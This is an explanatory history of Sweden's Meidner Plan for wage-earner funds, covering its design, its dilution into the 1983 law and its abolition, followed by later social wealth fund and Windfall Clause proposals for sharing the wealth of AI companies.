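# The Meidner Plan and public ownership of AI companies

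## What Meidner proposed in 1975–76

The Meidner Plan was a Swedish trade union proposal to use legislation to gradually transfer ownership of large companies from private shareholders to collective funds run by workers' organisations. Each year a company would issue new shares worth about a fifth of its profits and give them to these wage-earner funds for free. Within a few decades the funds would hold a majority stake in many of the country's larger firms. The economist Rudolf Meidner wrote the plan with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond for LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, which organises mainly manual workers. They presented it on 27 August 1975, according to Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025), and a revised report went to LO's congress in June 1976. Parliament never passed the plan, though it enacted a much weaker scheme in 1983. Its central mechanism,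 the compulsory share issue, has since reappeared in proposals for publicly owned investment funds and, in 2025–26, for public ownership of AI companies.

A resolution of LO's congress came close to a demand on the governing party. The Social Democratic Party had led Sweden almost without a break since 1932, and about three-quarters of its members belonged through their local union, according to Pontusson's *Radicalization and Retreat in Swedish Social Democracy*.

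### Equal pay and excess profits

The plan grew out of a problem with LO's solidaristic wage policy, under which workers doing the same job were to get the same pay whatever their employer could afford. Meidner and another LO economist, Gösta Rehn, had worked out the theory. According to Ikebe (2022), *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, a history that draws on LO's archives, LO adopted the policy at its 1951 congress and practised it from 1956 through central bargaining with the employers' confederation. The policy narrowed pay gaps and held back inflation. Its designers also expected it to make the economy more productive. A uniform wage squeezes the profits of inefficient firms until they improve or close, and it leaves efficient firms what Turner (1986), in *The Swedish Model*, calls "an extra margin for expansion". The state would retrain and relocate workers who lost their jobs.

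The problem was the extra profit that central wage agreements left with efficient companies. Suppose two companies make the same product. After paying for materials and machinery, the more efficient one has 130 kronor left for each hour of work, and the other has 105. If each group of workers bargained for what its own employer could afford, wages might settle at 115 kronor in the first company and 95 in the second, leaving profits of 15 and 10. A central agreement sets the wage at 100 in both. The less efficient company's profit then falls to 5 kronor an hour, and the more efficient company's doubles to 30.

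Workers in the efficient company have given up 15 kronor an hour, all of which went to the company's shareholders. This is what Meidner meant by excess profits. Their colleagues across the road have gained 5 kronor an hour, but that came out of their own employer's margin. The better the policy worked, the larger the excess profits became.

The size of this extra profit in practice is less certain. Westerberg (2022), in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, notes that employers short of labour often paid more than the central agreement required, which reduced it. Ikebe also cites research by Bengtsson showing that real wages grew faster than productivity between 1950 and 1980. This is good evidence against a general shift of income from labour to capital, but weaker evidence about the few very profitable exporters that LO's members had in mind, since an average can hide them.

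In December 1969, about 35 miners at Svappavaara, in the far north, began a sit-down strike, and within days about 5,000 of the region's 7,000 miners had joined them. They acted without their union's approval, mostly over working conditions and stagnant pay. Ikebe argues that central bargaining had left them few other ways to press their demands, because local unions had little say over wages and miners, who earned more than most workers, could expect little from a policy that favoured the low-paid.

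At LO's 1971 congress, delegates considered motions from the Metalworkers' Union and asked what to do about the extra profits companies had made because of wage restraint. LO's executive commissioned a study and put Meidner in charge.

### Aims, and the alternatives that failed them

*Employee Investment Funds* (Meidner 1978), the English edition of the 1976 report, lists three aims. The plan was meant to support the solidaristic wage policy by dealing with excess profits, to counter the concentration of wealth that arises when companies pay for their expansion out of their own profits, and to increase employees' influence over the economy. Expansion paid for out of profits concentrates wealth because every new factory belongs to the existing owners. In Sweden, the second aim was directed at the "fifteen families" who were said to control big business.

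The group also accepted tight constraints. The plan could not endanger full employment or the high investment that employment depended on. It had to be neutral towards costs, wages and prices, because companies could pass a new cost on to customers, which would cancel the redistribution. It also could not open new income gaps between groups of employees.

These conditions largely explain why Meidner's group did not simply ask for a higher tax on profits, one of the two solutions discussed in 1971. A tax takes cash out of the successful companies that the wage policy was supposed to help grow. *Los fondos de inversión de los asalariados en Suecia* (del Rosal, 2025) gives this as the main reason for preferring funds. A tax also doesn't change who owns the shares, which was decisive for Meidner. "We cannot change society without also changing ownership," he told a union magazine in 1975.

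Taxing companies in cash and letting a fund buy shares with the proceeds would not have solved this, because existing owners could easily decline to sell. According to a later LO and party report cited by Ikebe, only about 130 of some 100,000 Swedish joint-stock companies were listed on a stock exchange, and only 3 to 6 percent of the listed shares changed hands in a year.

Individual profit-sharing was the more tempting alternative, and most foreign models included it. West German union economists had been designing profit-sharing funds since the 1950s, and in 1972 their confederation backed a plan under which companies would pay 4 to 15 percent of profits, in their own shares, into funds in which individual workers would own stakes. Meidner and Hedborg went to study these ideas in 1974. Meidner later recalled that he was still half inclined towards individual savings when, on a train at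 Heidelberg station, Hedborg pointed to an advertisement showing a beaming worker receiving a share certificate from a bank clerk. Hedborg asked whether this was what he wanted, and Meidner said no.

Their case against individual ownership was practical as well as ideological. People who own shares can sell them, and the buyers tend to be people who are already better off, so after some years ownership becomes concentrated again. Individual owners also have reason to press for high dividends now. A scheme that rewards people for working at a profitable company also creates the kind of pay gap that the solidaristic wage policy was meant to remove. Under the collective solution, however, no worker would ever receive anything personally, which Ikebe counts as a political weakness of the Swedish proposals.

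Other trade unionists thought the whole approach was mistaken. IG Metall, the largest West German union, opposed even collective funds because it believed they would tie unions to the companies' interests and leave less room for wage claims. Rehn also opposed the Swedish version, which Meidner saw as the logical next step in the wage policy.

### How the share issue worked

The calculation began with a company's yearly profit before tax. The group considered using the wage bill or value added instead. It chose profit because profit measures the growth of capital, according to *Ett Sverige med Meidners löntagarfonder* (Erixon and Hortlund, 2005), a critical study for the free-market think tank Timbro. The funds were to take part of that growth and leave alone what shareholders already had.

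The rate was 20 percent of all profits, so a company with no profit would issue no shares. Westerberg gives a range of 10 to 20 percent, but Ikebe quotes the report as ruling out anything lower than 20. Meidner's group did not try to separate excess profits from the rest, so a profitable company would issue shares even if it had gained nothing from wage restraint. This suits the second and third aims better than the first.

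The accounts conflict on how large a company had to be for the scheme to cover it. Del Rosal gives a threshold of 50 employees and adds that the 1976 version dropped it. Ikebe, and Erixon and Hortlund, both cite the 1976 report directly and agree that it set a threshold between 50 and 100 employees but left the exact number open. The congress then changed this, which probably explains del Rosal's remark. According to LO, only about 4,400 of Sweden's 249,000 firms had 50 or more employees in 1972, but two-thirds of the employees worked in them. The scheme excluded cooperatives and state companies, and the group wanted a separate solution for the media.

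Multinationals were to issue shares based only on their Swedish profits, which gave them a reason to report those profits elsewhere. Meidner's group admitted that such manipulation was hard to detect. It suggested that if a company reported abnormally low profits in Sweden, the authorities could apply a standard profit based on the results of the whole corporate group.

Erixon and Hortlund reproduce a worked example of the compulsory share issue from the 1975 book. A company with capital of 100,000 kronor makes a profit of 10,000. It pays out 4,000 in dividends and tax and keeps the other 6,000, which raises its capital to 106,000. It owes the fund one fifth of the profit, or 2,000 kronor, which it pays by issuing new shares instead of in cash. At the end of the year, the old shareholders own 104,000 kronor of the capital and the fund owns 2,000, or just under 2 percent.

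The 2,000 kronor stay in the company, which has as much money to spend on machines as it would have had without the plan. The old shareholders bear the whole cost, as their part of the business is worth 104,000 kronor instead of 106,000. Their holding has been diluted, meaning they have as many shares as before but each represents a smaller part of the company. Companies could deduct the transfer from their taxable profit, which reduced the loss somewhat.

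When a company issues new shares, existing owners can normally buy enough of them to keep their percentage of the company. Meidner's plan would have reserved all the new shares for the funds by law.

Someone has to price a company's existing shares to work out how many new ones 2,000 kronor will buy. The group left the pricing method unclear in its 1975 book, and according to Erixon and Hortlund, people were confused about it even at the press conference. In 1976 the group chose to value the company's actual assets rather than use stock market prices, because the Swedish market was small and a few large shareholders could move it. Party committees continued to cite valuation as a technical obstacle for years. Ikebe thinks nobody ever showed the asset method to be unworkable.

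The group also proposed that the fund's shares carry voting rights no weaker than those of other shares, because some old Swedish shares carried 1,000 times as many votes as others in the same company. It also wanted to repeal a Companies Act rule that barred any single shareholder from casting more than 20 percent of the votes.

The funds could never sell their shares. Meidner's group wrote of the need to keep this capital working inside the companies, "We cannot stress this enough." A central equalisation fund would pool the dividends, so that employees of unprofitable firms and of the state benefited as much as anyone else. Erixon and Hortlund report that about a quarter of this money was to go towards buying shares in companies' ordinary share issues, so that the fund's own stake would not be diluted. Much of the rest would pay for union education, research and cultural activities. Meidner's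 group saw the education as the best protection against a few officials running everything.

Dividends and votes went to different bodies. Local unions in each company would cast the first 20 percent of the votes. At a company earning 10 percent on its capital, the fund's stake would take about twelve years to reach that level, so for over a decade the local unions would have held all the employees' votes. Anything above 20 percent belonged to a fund for the whole industry. Unions in that industry would choose about half of its board and unions from other parts of the economy the other half, with one or two representatives of society added. (Del Rosal has employers helping to run the funds, but Ikebe, working from the original text, gives them no seats.)

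The group gave the industry funds the larger vote because it feared what it called "company egoism", in which workers side with their own firm against others. The sociologist Walter Korpi later argued that in an economic democracy every citizen should help elect the funds' boards. Meidner and Hedborg rejected this because they saw control by the people who produce as the purpose of the plan.

### How fast the funds would have grown

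The arithmetic is short. Let s be the fraction of profits that the company must issue as shares, and r its yearly profit divided by the company value used to price those shares. Each year the total stock of shares grows by a factor of 1 + s·r. The old owners' holding stays the same size, so after t years it makes up (1 + s·r)^(−t) of the total, and the fund owns the remainder:

fund's share = 1 − (1 + s·r)^(−t)

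Del Rosal reaches the same formula by adding up the shares issued each year. With s at 20 percent and r at 10 percent, the stock of shares grows by 2 percent a year and the fund owns half of it after 35 years. Meidner's published times are slightly longer.

| Yearly profit as a share of company value | Formula | Worked example carried forward | Meidner's published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 35.0 years | 36.4 years | about 35 years |
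| 15 percent | 23.4 years | 24.8 years | 25 years |
| 20 percent | 17.7 years | 19.1 years | 20 years |

Most of the gap arises because the simple formula uses the company's value on the first day of the year to price the new shares. In Meidner's example, the company keeps part of the year's profit, so the old shareholders' capital has already grown to 104,000 kronor when the fund receives its 2,000. The effective r is then 10,000 divided by 104,000, or 9.6 percent. Carrying the example forward on the same assumptions gives the middle column, which fits the published figures closely. The rest of the gap is due to rounding, as the group's table shows only selected years (20, 25, 35 and 50), and at 10 percent it lists the fund's share as 49 percent after 35 years.

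The choice of r matters much more than this. If shares are priced at twenty times yearly profits, as a stock market might price them, r falls to 5 percent and majority ownership takes 70 years. Valuing a company by its assets instead usually gets the funds to a majority sooner, because profitable companies tend to sell for more than the book value of their assets. But some in LO's discussions pointed out that share prices might collapse when the plan was introduced, in which case market pricing would have given the funds more shares for the same profit.

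Erixon and Hortlund applied the scheme to the real accounts of 16 Swedish companies between 1980 and 2000. In the 14 companies with figures from the start, the funds would have ended up owning 31 percent on average, compared with 32 percent in Meidner's table for 20 years at a 10 percent profit. Their holdings would have ranged from 14 percent in the property company Hufvudstaden to 44 percent in Electrolux. If the funds had also spent all their dividends on more shares, they would have owned 39 percent on average and held a majority in 5 of the 16 companies.

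The two authors raise one serious doubt about their own numbers. The accounts come from a country where owners had no takeover to fear. Shareholders facing a slow takeover would have had every reason to pay themselves the company's reserves while they still could. On that assumption, the funds would win control sooner, by 11 years at the bearing maker SKF, but the company would have much less capital. This scenario rests on a model of how owners behave, not on observation. It still challenges the plan's promise that investment would not suffer, and the calculations do not rule it out.

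### From draft to congress

Over the autumn and winter of 1975–76, LO put the first version to its members. Study groups worked through material written by Meidner's team, and about 18,000 members answered the questions in it. Ninety-five percent wanted dividends to go to collective uses rather than to individuals, and respondents overwhelmingly supported giving local unions a direct vote. Many thought the threshold of 50 employees was too high, and some wanted no threshold. The respondents were union members who had chosen to take part and had just read the team's case, so their replies are a poor guide to what Swedish workers in general thought. The replies did affect the text, including the 20 percent of votes it gave local unions.

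Otherwise, few major points changed between the two versions, despite months of debate. One was valuation, which the 1975 book had left open. The 1976 report also stated a size threshold, on which the book had been vague.

Accounts of what the congress decided in June 1976 differ somewhat. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's $8 Trillion Question* reports that LO adopted the plan unanimously and the delegates broke into the Internationale. Ikebe also reports that LO adopted the plan, but records one successful amendment. Torsten Sjödal, speaking for metalworkers' branches around Jönköping, a district of small firms, argued that a worker counts the same in a small company as in a large one. After LO's president, Gunnar Nilsson, backed the change, the congress voted to set the threshold "as low as possible".

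The preface to Meidner's English edition gives a more guarded account. According to the preface, the congress "accepted the report as a basis for further work". It endorsed the basic principles and an outline, but agreed to keep an open mind about how fast the funds should grow, which companies they should cover and who should administer them. The preface dates from 1978, when LO was already negotiating a milder version with the party, and it may understate the enthusiasm at the congress. But the two accounts are compatible. The delegates committed LO to collective ownership through compulsory share issues and left the funds' growth rate, scope and administration for later negotiation.

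## How the plan was weakened, enacted and abolished

In September 1976, three months after LO's congress, the Social Democrats lost power for the first time in 44 years. The Centre Party's stand against nuclear power did more to shape the election than the funds did. Ikebe found in the Social Democratic leaders' minutes that they treated the funds as one possible factor among several. *Employee Financial Participation*, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's overview of European schemes, repeats a common explanation that voters punished the party for turning radical, but its loss of only 0.8 percent of the vote doesn't support this very well. The party rewrote the plan during its six years in opposition.

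### The revisions

In spring 1977, a joint group from LO and the party, convened by Hedborg, began work on a version both could support. The party's main representative was Kjell-Olof Feldt, its shadow finance minister, who thought Sweden was consuming too much and investing too little. Meidner's group had promised only that the funds would not harm investment. Feldt wanted them to increase it, and this became a fourth official aim.

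The group published its compromise in February 1978. It kept the compulsory share issue at 20 percent of profits, but only for companies with at least 500 employees. The party's side had argued that family firms would be hard to monitor and politically damaging to include. It had also wanted companies to be able to opt out when the funds owned around 45 percent, before they reached a majority. LO refused, but agreed that parliament would reset the rate every five years. Two new national "development funds" would collect a charge on wages, starting at 0.75 percent and rising to 3 percent, and invest the money in industry. Employees would therefore pay for some of the new investment by forgoing wage increases.

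This was still too much for the party leader, Olof Palme. In June 1978 he told the party's board that the party had never decided it wanted employees to own most of the country's firms, and that voters would be strongly against it. The board endorsed the "principles" of wage-earner funds and put off the rest. After a heated debate, the party congress upheld that position in September.

Feldt chaired the next joint group, which dropped the compulsory share issue in 1980. Its members feared that critics would call the issue confiscation, and that a mechanism so foreign to the existing economy would have unpredictable effects. Companies would instead pay in cash, and only on profits above a "normal" level. Exempting normal profits could by itself cut the payments by two-thirds, based on figures for 1978 and 1979. The funds would then buy shares from willing sellers, which made them dependent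 on the owners they had originally been meant to replace. The group's own report included figures showing how few Swedish shares came up for sale, but Feldt thought owners would cooperate if the funds did not threaten them.

LO and the party accepted Feldt's version in 1981, as part of an economic programme built on wage restraint and exports. Feldt proposed giving employees a collective share of profits so that Sweden could move a large amount of income from wages to profits without "hard and bitter struggles" in the labour market. The original funds were meant to recover some of the profit created by past wage restraint, whereas Feldt's were meant to persuade unions to accept more restraint.

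The Social Democrats returned to government in 1982. In May 1983 Feldt, now finance minister, weakened the proposal again by ending payments after seven years and limiting how much of any company a fund could own.

### The opposition campaign

Business leaders were not especially alarmed at first. In an October 1975 survey of about 400 of them, a third expected a catastrophe if the plan went through, but two-thirds predicted that the Social Democrats would tone it down before the election. Employers offered an alternative in the Waldenström report of 1976, which proposed voluntary schemes in individual companies. Employees would own personal shares and could withdraw them after some years. Kärrylä notes in *A Cautionary Tale*, a study of how Finland received the Swedish debate, that employers and centre-right parties would normally have welcomed such a model. But small-business owners wanted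 no compromise, and the new leaders of the employers' confederation came to agree with them. Employers launched their first coordinated campaign against the plan in April 1978.

Unions outside LO were also divided. The archives show that in July 1978 a working group of TCO, the main white-collar confederation, proposed collective funds and explicitly rejected individual shares, although Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung reports that the white-collar unions preferred individual accounts. Members of TCO's large private-sector union, SIF, many of whom were middle managers, resisted, and the employers encouraged them. According to one survey, 70 percent of SIF's members wanted TCO to stay out of the matter. TCO's 1979 congress took no position. A state commission with members from the parties, unions and employers broke up in 1981 after six years without agreeing on anything.

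The employers' confederation had planned to spend about 1.4 million kronor campaigning against the funds in 1978. By one estimate, it spent 60 million in 1982, more than all the parties together spent on that year's election. Opponents of union-run funds outnumbered supporters by 13 percentage points in 1979 and by 39 points in 1982, but the Social Democrats still won the election.

On 4 October 1983, about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against "fund socialism". Some 200 local committees had recruited the marchers, mostly small-business owners, and the organisers had hired buses, trains and planes to bring them. During parliament's final debate on the funds, a press photographer photographed Feldt writing a rhyme that called them "shit". Parliament passed the law on 21 December by 164 votes to 158. Only the Social Democrats voted for it, while the Left Party Communists abstained.

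Business fought hardest against the mildest version of the plan. Ikebe's explanation is that opposing the funds gave a common cause to large exporters and other employers, who disagreed with each other about whether to keep central wage bargaining.

### The 1983 law

The law set up five regional funds inside the national pension system, starting in 1984. Their money came from a payroll contribution and a 20 percent tax on companies' inflation-adjusted profits above an exemption, which Kärrylä puts at 1 million kronor. Each fund received 400 million kronor a year, also adjusted for inflation, to buy shares. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of a company. Kärrylä applies this limit to all the funds combined, but Ikebe applies it to each fund, which fits the joint ceiling of 40 percent in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's account.

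| | 1976 plan | 1983 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of shares | New shares that companies had to issue to the funds for free | Shares the funds bought with tax money |
| Speed | 20 percent of all profits every year, with no end date; a majority in about 35 years at a 10 percent profit | Payments for seven years only; no fund above 8 percent of a company |
| Control | Local unions cast the first 20 percent of votes, industry funds the rest | Regional boards of nine, five of them union nominees; unions received half the voting rights |
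| Use of returns | Share purchases, union education, research and culture | 3 percent of the funds' capital to the pension system each year |

Politicians, officials and managers of state or cooperative firms filled the other four seats on each board, because private business refused to take part.

Sweden never tried the compulsory share issues that Meidner proposed. The 1983 law did not require companies to dilute existing owners by issuing new shares to the funds. The funds' record is therefore evidence about small, union-influenced investors buying shares on the market, and it cannot show how Meidner's mechanism would have affected ownership, investment or wages.

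### The record, 1984–90

Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, concluded that the funds generally met the financial objectives in the law. But the funds' small holdings and the seven-year limit on payments left them little scope to support the solidaristic wage policy or influence company decisions. The two researchers judged that the funds achieved little for economic democracy compared with the Swedish legislation of the 1970s, which had given employees seats on company boards and rights of codetermination.

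By 1990 the funds had accumulated around 15 billion kronor, or 2.7 percent of the roughly 550 billion that companies on the Stockholm exchange were worth. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung gives a similar figure of 2.6 percent. Under Meidner's plan, seven years of share issues would have given the funds about an eighth of every covered company that earned 10 percent a year.

Researchers disagree slightly about the returns. One analysis that Ikebe cites found that the funds' assets grew by an average of 15 percent a year between 1984 and 1991, despite the crash of 1990. Much of this growth came from a booming stock market, and if the figure isn't adjusted for inflation, which reached 11.5 percent in 1990, the real gain was much smaller. Westerberg finds that the funds fell slightly short of their financial targets, and blames inexperienced boards, too few investment opportunities and hostility from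 business. Westerberg's study follows the funds to 1994, through the worst of Sweden's financial crisis, which may explain some of the difference from Pontusson and Kuruvilla. Neither finding suggests that union-nominated boards were reckless with the money.

In a typical listed company, the funds had between 1 and 3 percent of the votes. The five funds and an older public pension fund together held more than 8 percent in 20 companies, but in each of these another shareholder held more. The funds' boards spread their money widely, like cautious investors, and made little attempt to build a controlling stake in any company. Gunnar Nilsson, who had been LO's president when its congress adopted the plan, called the result "a little joke in the margin".

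The funds could hardly have saved the solidaristic wage policy, because it was already breaking down. In 1983, the year the law passed, employers persuaded the Metalworkers' Union to sign a separate wage agreement, and pay gaps among LO's members widened over the rest of the decade.

### Abolition

Payments stopped on schedule in 1990, and hardly anyone asked to extend them. In March 1991 the Social Democratic government proposed merging the funds into a new set of pension funds, but it lost the election that autumn. The centre-right parties had promised since the 1985 campaign to abolish the funds and spend the assets on education and research. Carl Bildt's new government dissolved the funds in 1992 and moved their assets into a temporary fund.

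About 14 billion kronor eventually went to foundations that finance scientific research. Another 6.5 billion went to a new public pension fund, the Sixth AP Fund, to invest in small and medium-sized Swedish firms. The total of 20.5 billion is more than the funds had accumulated by 1990, presumably because the investments gained value before the final division.

According to Westerberg, the centre-right parties chose the recipients partly so that a later Social Democratic government could not restore the funds, which would have been easier if the money had stayed in one place. They also wanted to improve the business climate and compensate companies for the taxes they had paid.

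### The main objections

Opponents warned that the funds would concentrate economic power in the hands of union officials. The local unions' first claim on votes offered some protection, but once the funds held a majority, most of the power would have passed to the industry boards. LO was also very centralised. Ikebe, who sympathises with the plan, reports that the central bodies controlling wage negotiations and strikes rarely faced a contested election. Many active members wanted the original plan and protested when the party dropped it, but they had no effective way to organise against their leaders. They would probably have had no more control over the same leaders once the funds owned Volvo. The 1983 law avoided this problem only by keeping the funds too small to control any company.

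A second objection was that investment would fall or move abroad. Feldt argued that the original funds would discourage private saving while the economy still depended on it. Meidner's group expected share prices to fall once, as investors adjusted to lower returns, and investment to recover afterwards. It conceded that panic selling or an investment strike could follow if parliament introduced the funds "in an atmosphere of strong political disagreement", which is what happened. The group suggested that tax and industrial policy could counter this, but never worked out the measures in detail. Carl De Geer, who ran the investment company Investor, was less worried about the plan. He told Meidner in 1975 that the talk of confiscation was exaggerated and that a gradual transfer would not damage companies' productive capacity. Exchange controls would have made it harder to move money abroad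 in the 1970s. The government abolished them in the late 1980s, and much Swedish capital then went to other European countries even though the enacted funds were tiny.

The plan also offered little to people without jobs. A pensioner or a parent at home would have had almost no say in the funds and no direct claim on their dividends. Meidner and Hedborg had defended this on principle, but later versions included some concessions. Under the 1978 compromise, representatives of society at large were to form a majority of the members of one of the two development funds, and the 1983 law sent part of the returns to pensions. But these pensions were earnings-related, so someone who had never held a job gained nothing from them.

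Some on the left argued that the funds would draw unions into managing capitalism. Giddings (2019), in *Sweden's 'radical' Meidner plan was a defeat of the workers*, writes that a union whose fund grows with company profits has a reason to prevent strikes and hold down wages. Giddings presents the plan as a response to the unofficial strikes of 1976, although Meidner had published it the year before. The argument about wages fits Feldt's version well, because Feldt openly offered the funds in return for wage restraint. It is weaker against the 1976 plan, which pooled dividends across companies and paid none to individual workers. Even with pooled dividends, though, union representatives with a majority of the votes would have had to close plants and set budgets while their colleagues negotiated wages with the same company.

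### Why it failed

In Ikebe's account, Palme and other party leaders blocked the plan because they believed in a mixed economy with private owners, and LO gave way to preserve its alliance with the party. Around January 1978, the leaders told LO that they did not accept majority ownership by workers as the goal. The employers' first big campaign began three months later, and the huge one of 1981–83 targeted a proposal that no longer contained compulsory share issues. This chronology is a serious problem for the many accounts that credit the employers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung names their resistance, together with the divisions among unions, as the most important factor, and Jacobin blames "terrified elites".

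Despite the timing, business may still have had some influence. In a confidential memo in January 1978, the party secretary, Sten Andersson, worried that owners might hold back investment to stop the funds. Owners who control investment can influence a government without advertising, and Ikebe accepts that this power mattered. The campaign probably did more to make the funds unpopular and easy to abolish.

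Warner, in *What is it actually about?*, also traces the party's decisions but puts more weight on how much each side cared. Capital owners saw the funds as a threat to their existence and mobilised against them. Most Social Democratic leaders, voters and union members thought the funds had little to do with their daily lives. This helps explain why the party leadership could drop the plan with so little political damage, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong support Ikebe finds among active LO members.

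In an explanation published in 2005, Meidner said the labour movement had missed a chance to compromise. He thought LO, TCO, the Social Democrats and the Liberals were close enough to agree in autumn 1978, but no leading politician brought them together. He also thought the funds had looked more radical than they needed to. Slogans such as "now we take over!" and vague details about how the funds would work had made it easy for opponents to frighten people.

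An agreement of that kind might have produced funds that had broader support and lasted longer, but it probably would not have saved the compulsory share issue. Palme had already rejected automatic majority ownership, and TCO proposed in July 1978 that companies pay in cash.

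## How the idea returned as a fund for all citizens

Proposals for compulsory share issues returned in Britain and the United States in the late 2010s. Neither country had a national wage policy like LO's, so there were no excess profits in Meidner's sense to recover. Supporters wanted to reduce wealth inequality and change who votes companies' shares. They disagreed about whether the shares should belong to each company's employees or to all citizens.

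### Three proposals from 2018 and 2019

In *The Meidner Plan for Socialism*, Matt Bruenig, who runs the American left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, compares the Swedish plan's compulsory share issue to a corporate income tax that takes no cash out of the company. Dilution might discourage investors, but Bruenig expects the extra profits from wage restraint to make up for much of what they lose. That argument works only in a country with wage restraint, so it can't be used to defend an American version.

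In August 2018, Bruenig published his own plan for a social wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to the whole population. The government would gradually build up a portfolio of stocks, bonds and property, called the American Solidarity Fund, and give every adult one share in it. People's Policy Project says people could not sell their shares but would receive a yearly dividend, which In These Times puts at several thousand dollars. Meidner expected that individually owned shares would be resold to richer buyers, which the ban on sales would prevent. Bruenig discusses the Meidner Plan as a precedent but took the design mainly from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

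In September 2018 John McDonnell, the British Labour Party's finance spokesman, proposed "inclusive ownership funds" for employees. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for US president, proposed a larger version. The terms of Labour's plan below come from Tax Journal (2018). Those of Sanders's plan come from *Democratic employee ownership funds*, published by The Next System Project, a research group that supported the policy.

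| | Bruenig, 2018 | Labour, 2018 | Sanders, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any the fund invests in | Those with more than 250 employees | All listed companies, and others with at least $100 million in revenue or assets |
| Yearly transfer | Gradual, at no set rate | 1 percent of shares | At least 2 percent of shares |
| Ceiling | None stated | 10 percent | Transfers continue until the fund holds at least 20 percent |
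| Who votes the shares | The public fund | Trustees drawn from the employees | Trustees chosen by the employees |
| Who receives the income | Every adult, equally | Employees, up to £500 a year each; the rest pays for public services | Employees |

Labour and Sanders both set the transfer as a percentage of a company's shares instead of its profits, so a company that made a loss would have to hand over shares too. Sanders's rate of 2 percent a year matches Meidner's pace at a company earning 10 percent a year, where the fund would own 20 percent of the shares after eleven or twelve years. Sanders's transfers could stop at that point, but Meidner's would have continued even after the fund owned a majority.

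These two plans are less closely linked to Sweden than Bruenig's is. McDonnell credited a report by the British think tank IPPR, according to The Conversation, and Sanders followed the British design. The Bernie Sanders campaign's *Corporate Accountability and Democracy* doesn't mention Meidner, but IBW21's *He wants to mandate employee ownership of big companies* reports that socialist supporters were already making the comparison. That article describes the Swedish funds as using payroll taxes to buy majority stakes, which mixes up the 1976 plan and the 1983 law.

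Business leaders and the Conservatives attacked Labour's plan at once. The public seemed more open to the idea. In a YouGov poll that The Next System Project arranged in spring 2019, 55 percent of respondents supported making large companies put at least 10 percent of their shares into a workers' fund, and 20 percent opposed it. But Labour lost the 2019 general election and Sanders lost the nomination in 2020, so neither plan went further.

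### Employees or citizens as owners

In *Labour Should Be Campaigning For A Citizens' Wealth Fund* (Social Europe, 2018), Stewart Lansley, a British writer on inequality, argued for a fund that all citizens would own equally. Labour's plan left out the self-employed, public employees and everyone in small firms, including many of the lowest paid. Lansley wanted companies to make the same yearly share issue to the citizens' fund, which would have a board independent of the government. IPPR's *Owning the Future* describes a similar fund, paid for partly by a "scrip tax", which companies pay in shares.

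Two of Lansley's criticisms of Labour's plan are probably overstated. Lansley says only 11 percent of employees would benefit, but Casalicchio reported a figure of almost 11 million, about a third of everyone at work in Britain. Lansley also says the £500 cap would send most of the dividends to the Treasury. The estimated surplus was £2.1 billion, so this would be true only if those 11 million employees received less than about £190 each on average.

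Lansley's main point still holds, and it also applies to Sanders's plan. Sanders estimated that the funds would have covered 56 million workers, roughly a third of the American workforce. People outside the workforce would not have been covered.

Employee funds also tie a person's dividend to their employer. Sanders expected an average of more than $5,000 a year once the funds held 20 percent, but people at very profitable companies would receive far more than people at struggling ones. As a partial remedy, the Next System Project suggested that exceptionally profitable companies return some of the fund's dividends to society. Meidner's group proposed pooling dividends across companies to prevent such differences. A citizens' fund is therefore closer than Sanders's employee funds to the Meidner Plan in how it distributes income.

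Ownership by all citizens gives up control by organised workers. Under Bruenig's plan, a public fund would vote the shares, and Jacobin's *Why We Need a Social Wealth Fund* (2018) explains that it could use those votes for social goals such as reducing carbon emissions. Employees know how their company works and live with its decisions, and a union lets them act together. A person who owns one of more than 200 million identical shares has much less reason to monitor the fund's managers. The Sanders campaign complained that fewer than 50 people at three asset managers controlled the votes in the American economy, using other people's savings. A national fund could have the same problem, with public officials casting the votes instead.

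Furendal (2022), in *Work Justice and Collective Capital Institutions*, defends wage-earner funds as a remedy for unequal economic power as well as unequal wealth and income. He argues that they suit today's economy better than that of the 1970s. Barenberg, writing for OnLabor, wants American unions to apply Meidner's idea through their members' pension funds, which hold about $8 trillion. The pension funds would buy controlling stakes in non-union companies instead of avoiding them. Both arguments depend on unions being internally democratic, which was a weakness of LO.

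AI could also weaken the case for worker control. If AI systems do most of the work, a company will have few employees to elect trustees, and a strike will do it little harm. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss a related worry, based on the idea that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers. They compare policies by how much control each gives citizens over the machines and companies that would then produce most income. A basic income gives little, since people can only vote for the politicians who set it. With a state-owned fund, the state also votes as a shareholder, and the dividends continue even if the company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares individually can vote them directly.

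Trammell and Ho don't treat the loss of workers' bargaining power as decisive. Rich countries already support large groups whose labour has little market value, such as the elderly, and might continue to do so without any change in ownership.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known early proposal for sharing AI wealth left ownership alone. Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, define a windfall as yearly profits of at least about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets:

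- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output
- 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output
- 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output
- 50 percent of anything above that

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of that profit. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, so the company would have owed nothing.

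A company might agree to this because the expected cost is low when it signs. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) calculate that for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060, the promise would have an expected present cost of about $650 million in 2010 dollars. They accept that taxing windfalls might be better overall. But a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, not a political majority, and it could send money to countries that have no AI companies to tax.

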